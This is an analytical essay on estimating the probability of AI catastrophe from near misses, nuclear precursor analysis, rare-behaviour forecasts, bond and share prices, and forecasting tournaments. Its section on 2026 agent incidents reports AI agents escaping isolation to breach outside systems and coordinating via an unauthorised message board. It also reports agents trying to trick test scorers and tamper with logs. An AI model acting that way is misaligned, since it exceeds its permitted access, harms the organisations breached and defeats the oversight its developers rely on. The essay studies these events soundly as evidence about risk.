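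A forecaster who expects the danger to grow should also accept what the forecast implies for later years. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe reached 20% in the fourth year and keeps doubling, it will be 40% in the fifth and 80% in the sixth. The chance of six years without a catastrophe would then be only 8%. After six such years, someone who initially thought this path and one with yearly probabilities 40 times lower were equally likely should reduce their belief in the higher path to about 8%. A forecast this steep is easy to test, unless its author postpones the start of the doubling each time a year passes without a catastrophe.

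Price would object that waiting for such tests is the wrong standard. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. By the rule of three, establishing such a rate requires 30 million flights without a serious accident. Airlines operate that many in less than a year, but a clean AI record counted in years or new models will never be long enough.

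His principle explains why a small risk can deserve attention, but it does not provide evidence that the risk exists. People can imagine any number of disasters that would kill everyone, and most would meet a low threshold for attention. Price relies on evidence from outside the incident record, namely that some of the field's leading scientists are worried. That evidence is only as good as the scientists' grounds for worry, and four years without a catastrophe are too few to show whether those grounds are sound.

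## Near misses, tests and prices as evidence about AI catastrophes

If a catastrophe requires several failures in a row, people can study cases where only some of them happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began doing this systematically after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged a reactor core. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), plant operators report failures and unplanned shutdowns, and analysts use a model of the plant to calculate how likely each event was to lead to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is roughly one in a million or more, and as a significant precursor if it is one in a thousand or more.

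Few reports pass this test. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), analysts dismissed 141 of that year's 165 reports at the first screening. They identified ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection rather than a report.

### A storm at a nuclear plant

On 10 August 2020 a storm with winds of up to about 130 miles an hour damaged all six outside power sources of the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down, and two diesel generators powered the safety systems for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer in the water supply that cooled one generator, and operators bypassed it. The core was never damaged, but NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) puts the probability of core damage, given what had already gone wrong, at about 1 in 1,250. The analysts reached that figure as follows:

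1. They set the probability that a storm cuts off outside power to 1, because it had happened.
2. They marked as failed the equipment that had failed or was out of use, including the clogged strainer and a fire pump under maintenance.
3. They left nearly everything else at its usual failure probability, even if it had worked on the day.
4. They added up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in core damage.

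In the most likely sequence, which accounts for about 35% of the total, both generators fail, both high-pressure water systems fail, and nobody restores power within half an hour. The analysts could estimate the probability of each step because pumps and generators have long records of their own. They also allowed for failures with a common cause, and assumed that in a storm like this one about 13% of strainer blockages would affect both strainers.

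The estimated probability is still rough. Its 90% range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, and that covers only uncertainty about the numbers in the model. If the model had left out portable backup equipment, the probability would have been about ten times higher. Assuming that operators are five times as likely to make errors with that equipment more than doubles the probability. Most plant models also still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, and the NRC added earthquakes to all of them only by the end of 2017 and high winds in 2020.

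The yearly risk of core damage from storms like this is the conditional probability multiplied by how often they hit the plant each year. If one hit every 50 years, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 62,000. In a separate analysis of plants that might be vulnerable to similar storms, the NRC used the normal frequency of such power losses instead of setting it to 1.

Adding up the conditional probabilities of past events would overstate the danger. Suppose a plant has two generators, each of which fails independently in 10% of power cuts, and the core is damaged only if both fail. The true probability of core damage in a power cut is 1%. An analyst who follows the steps above will calculate 1% after the 81% of power cuts in which both generators work, 10% after the 18% in which one fails, and 100% after the 1% in which both fail. The average is 3.6%. The method treats failures that occurred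 as certain but gives each generator that worked its usual 10% chance of failing, so it is better for ranking near misses than for estimating how often accidents happen.

A few events also account for most of the total risk. The NRC counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them make up about 65% of the combined risk. Inside Climate News' *Google Data Centers Will Bring Nuclear Power Back To Tornado Country* reports that Duane Arnold was one of the two. The longer record is just as uneven. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that of 63,005 events and conditions evaluated between 1969 and 2005, 262 had a risk above one in a million and only three had a risk above one in ten. The number of near misses is therefore a poor measure of risk, and a decade without a severe one may be a misleading sample.

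### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions on a computer, were supposed to work in isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. It attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

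OpenAI let in outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings and covers 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, describes efforts lasting several days to trick the software that scored the agents' tests, including attempts to tamper with logs.

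Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. If the runs were independent and equally likely to include such actions, the 95% interval for the true frequency is about 4% to 15%. This is a usable estimate of how often agents overstep under those conditions, and nobody could get it by counting news reports.

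None of these events met the Californian definition of a catastrophe. Whether they came close depends on the probability that such a breach turns into a catastrophe. Multiplying this by the number of breaches a year gives the yearly rate of catastrophes that begin this way. With four breaches a year, the possibilities are:

| Chance that a breach becomes a catastrophe | Average wait for a catastrophe |
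|---|---|
| 0.08%, as at Duane Arnold | 310 years |
| 1% | 25 years |
| 10% | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 6 months |

The incidents provide evidence about the number of breaches, but hardly any about which row is right. Even if the breaches were independent trials, four without a catastrophe (one by OpenAI's agents and three by Anthropic's models) would rule out only a chance above 53% that a breach leads to catastrophe. The 700 agents in the July attack certainly were not independent, since they shared a message board.

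One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the July attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. Calling it a warning is reasonable, because anyone who was confident that developers could keep capable agents isolated should be less confident now. Whether there will be another warning depends on how quickly a later breach could become a catastrophe, and the July attack does not settle that.

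### Steps without failure rates

A precursor analysis of the July attack would set the probability that isolation failed to 1, then estimate the probability of the other failures needed for a catastrophe. Suppose there were four: staff notice too late, the agents pursue something seriously harmful, they obtain the means to do it, and outside defences fail. If each has a probability of 1%, all four happen once in 100 million breaches. If each has a probability of 30%, they happen once in about 120. Nobody has measured any of these four probabilities, so neither figure is absurd.

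The failures may also be correlated. Four independent failures with a probability of 10% each have a joint probability of 1 in 10,000. But a model that can get past one defence may well get past the next. If the first failure has a probability of 10%, and each later one has a probability of 50% once the earlier ones have happened, the joint probability is 1 in 80. Nuclear analysts have data on how often two strainers clog together, but there is no similar record for the defences around an AI system.

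The agents' aims pose a harder problem. A generator has none, so it fails a monthly test for much the same reasons as it would fail in a storm. The agents in July were trying to influence the scoring of a test, so their behaviour is limited evidence of what they would do with an aim that required hurting people. The reduced safeguards may have made the breach more likely than it would be with a released model, but a developer who tests dangerous abilities will keep creating such conditions.

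Outsiders could measure some of the missing rates if they had enough access. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases. Repeated runs would give a failure rate for AI agents, as monthly tests do for generators. In the July case, three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also draws attention to what OpenAI had not disclosed.

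### From test queries to millions of users

Developers can ask a model thousands of questions before release, but users may ask it billions. A harmful answer that comes up once in ten million queries will probably not appear in the tests but will occur often in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to forecast such behaviour from a test in which it never appears.

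The method estimates the probability that a given query will produce the harmful behaviour each time it is asked, rather than just recording whether each answer was harmful. One query might have a probability of one in a billion and another one in a million. Neither is likely to produce the behaviour in a test, but the second is a thousand times as likely to do so as the first. The method then uses only the highest probabilities to estimate how the maximum grows as the number of queries increases.

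The growth follows a regular pattern. Write the highest probability as 10^(−L), so that a smaller L means more danger. For each tenfold increase in the number of queries, L shrinks by roughly the same proportion. Suppose a developer tests up to 10,000 queries and finds that L falls by a quarter each time:

| Number of queries | L | Highest probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
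| 1,000 (tested) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (tested) | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |
| 10 million (forecast) | 1.9 | 1 in 79 |

In this example, the developer has probably never seen a harmful answer, but can expect at least one of ten million queries to produce one more than 1% of the time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* tested its forecasts on behaviour such as help with dangerous chemistry, and found that they could work for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test contained. This makes progress on the missing-event problem by replacing a count of zero with a measurement of how close each query came to producing a harmful answer.

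The result then depends on the tail continuing as before. If L shrinks by 10% for each further tenfold increase, the worst query among ten million has a probability of about 1 in 1,900. If L shrinks by 40%, the probability is about 1 in 9. The developer has to choose between these rates using a few extreme queries. Economists had the same difficulty with the sizes of economic disasters.

The forecast also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers did. Someone who wants a harmful answer will keep rewording the request until it works, and so will find bad queries much faster than random users would. The forecast can fail more seriously if the behaviour depends on a condition that the test never includes. A forecast based on thousands of agents working alone would have had no data on what agents do when they can exchange messages, as they did in July. This is a peso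 problem inside the test, and more queries of the same kind would not remove it.

Even with an accurate forecast of a behaviour, a developer who wants to estimate the chance of a catastrophe still needs to know how likely a user is to act on the answer, succeed and escape notice. These are the same steps that were missing from the precursor analysis.

### Long-term interest rates

Economists have looked for the probability of an AI catastrophe in asset prices, as they did with devaluations and crashes. The best-known proposal is by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They argue that people who expect AI to make them much richer will save less, and that people who expect it to kill everyone will also save less, so either belief should raise real interest rates. In the simplest version,

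real interest rate = ρ + γg + x,

where ρ is impatience, γ is relative risk aversion, g is expected growth and x is the yearly probability of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and g at 2%, the rate is 3%. A 10% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 13%, and certain growth of 30% a year, their threshold for transformative AI that goes well, would raise it to 31%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the link between real interest rates and growth with data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts for 89. In the forum post that became the paper, they noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong.

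Investors could also be worried about both extinction and a disaster that people survive without the safe interest rate changing, because in the rare-disaster model the risk of a survivable disaster lowers the rate. With a risk aversion of 4, a dollar is worth 16 times as much after consumption halves, so each percentage point of yearly risk that this happens lowers the rate by 15 points. A yearly extinction risk of 1% would raise the rate by one point, and a yearly chance of just 0.07% that AI halves consumption would cancel this out.

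The evidence from actual bond yields is hard to interpret. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields fell around the release dates of major AI models. In its simple model, this meant that investors had lowered their expectations of growth, their fear of extinction, or both. A later version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), covered 30 releases from November 2022 to December 2025. It found that yields stayed lower for weeks and that the falls were concentrated around releases that forecasters took as good news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi now suggest that investors may take transformative AI seriously.

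If so, yields moved in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) treats the falls as a puzzle, and Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt that they simply reflect lower expected growth. Fear of a survivable harm, such as losing one's income to AI, could also lower yields. But the 2025 version of *Market Beliefs* did not attribute the falls to greater uncertainty about growth, which is some evidence against this explanation.

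High interest rates would also be ambiguous. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that people with more wealth when advanced AI arrives will control more of the AI. Everyone therefore wants to keep their savings, and competition for that future wealth could raise interest rates to between 10% and 16% without any fear of extinction.

### Share prices and the states where nothing pays

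Shares in AI companies might rise because investors want protection against losses from AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden leap in AI that increases total output by half but reduces an ordinary household's consumption by a quarter. AI companies gain most from the leap. Their shares therefore partly compensate the household for its loss, so it will pay extra for them. Some of these leaps end in human extinction, in which case the shares pay nothing.

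| Yearly chance of a leap | Share of leaps that end in extinction | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares, in years of dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | None | 21.2 | 12.3 |
| 1.0% | None | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

The top and bottom rows have almost the same prices, although the risk of extinction is zero in the top row and 0.2% a year, or about 14% over 75 years, in the bottom row. An investor could not tell the two worlds apart from these prices. Extinction risk also lowers the price of AI shares in this model, so investors' alarm about extinction could be mistaken for reduced excitement about AI.

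Chen generated most of the paper with AI agents, and he lists its faults in the preface. One is a proposition about blocking AI development that is wrong as stated because his instructions contained a flaw that the agents failed to notice. The prices above do not depend on that proposition, and his formula reproduces the figures for other shares. But the model is an illustration, since he chose the size of the leap and the household's loss rather than estimating them from data.

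A security that pays $1 million if AI causes human extinction is worth nothing to a buyer, who would not be alive to collect. Someone who is certain that extinction will happen next year should pay nothing for it, and so should someone who thinks it impossible. The price would be zero whatever the odds, so economists could not use it to estimate them. Put options on shares did have a price that economists could use to estimate the odds of a crash, although they had to separate those odds from investors' dislike of crashes.

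Insurance against less extreme catastrophes could have an informative price, because an event that killed 100 people or destroyed $1 billion of property would leave insurers, courts and customers in place. Ordinary policies don't provide such a price, because they cap what the insurer pays. If a policy covers losses up to $10 million, its fair premium is the same whether the worst possible accident would cost $20 million or $20 billion.

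Insurers can also refuse to cover a risk. In 2025 several American insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from business policies. An insurer may exclude a risk because it expects large losses, because it can't estimate them, or because it fears thousands of simultaneous claims from customers who use the same model. It can charge for independent losses of known probability, but a failure shared by every copy of a model could bankrupt it even if that failure were unlikely. Exclusions are therefore some evidence of concern, but no one can calculate a probability from them.

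### Forecasts that cannot fail soon

Forecasters can estimate the probability of outcomes that no contract covers. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. That figure reflects the views of only those researchers who chose to reply.

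A forecasting tournament that began the same year shows how far informed people disagree. It included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions about world events. Their median probabilities for the period up to 2100 were:

| | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

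Waiting would take far too long to decide between the two forecasts in the upper row. Spread evenly over the period, they amount to 0.16% and 0.03% a year. Under either forecast, the chance of four years without such a catastrophe was more than 99%. It would take about 2,200 years without one to favour the superforecasters by 20 to 1. If most of the danger lies decades ahead, the early years provide even less evidence.

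Their records on other questions help a little. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated progress, and the result favours the specialists by almost 4 to 1. Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive have also moved earlier. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who later helped to investigate the July attack, gave a median date of 2050, and two years later she gave 2040. But someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill people, so these results should change the catastrophe forecasts much less than the forecasts of progress.

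Forecasters could build a more relevant record from smaller events, such as breaches during tests or accidents that cost $10 million. But to show that events they rate at 2% do not happen 12% of the time, they would need about 24 independent forecasts at 2%, with none of the predicted events occurring.
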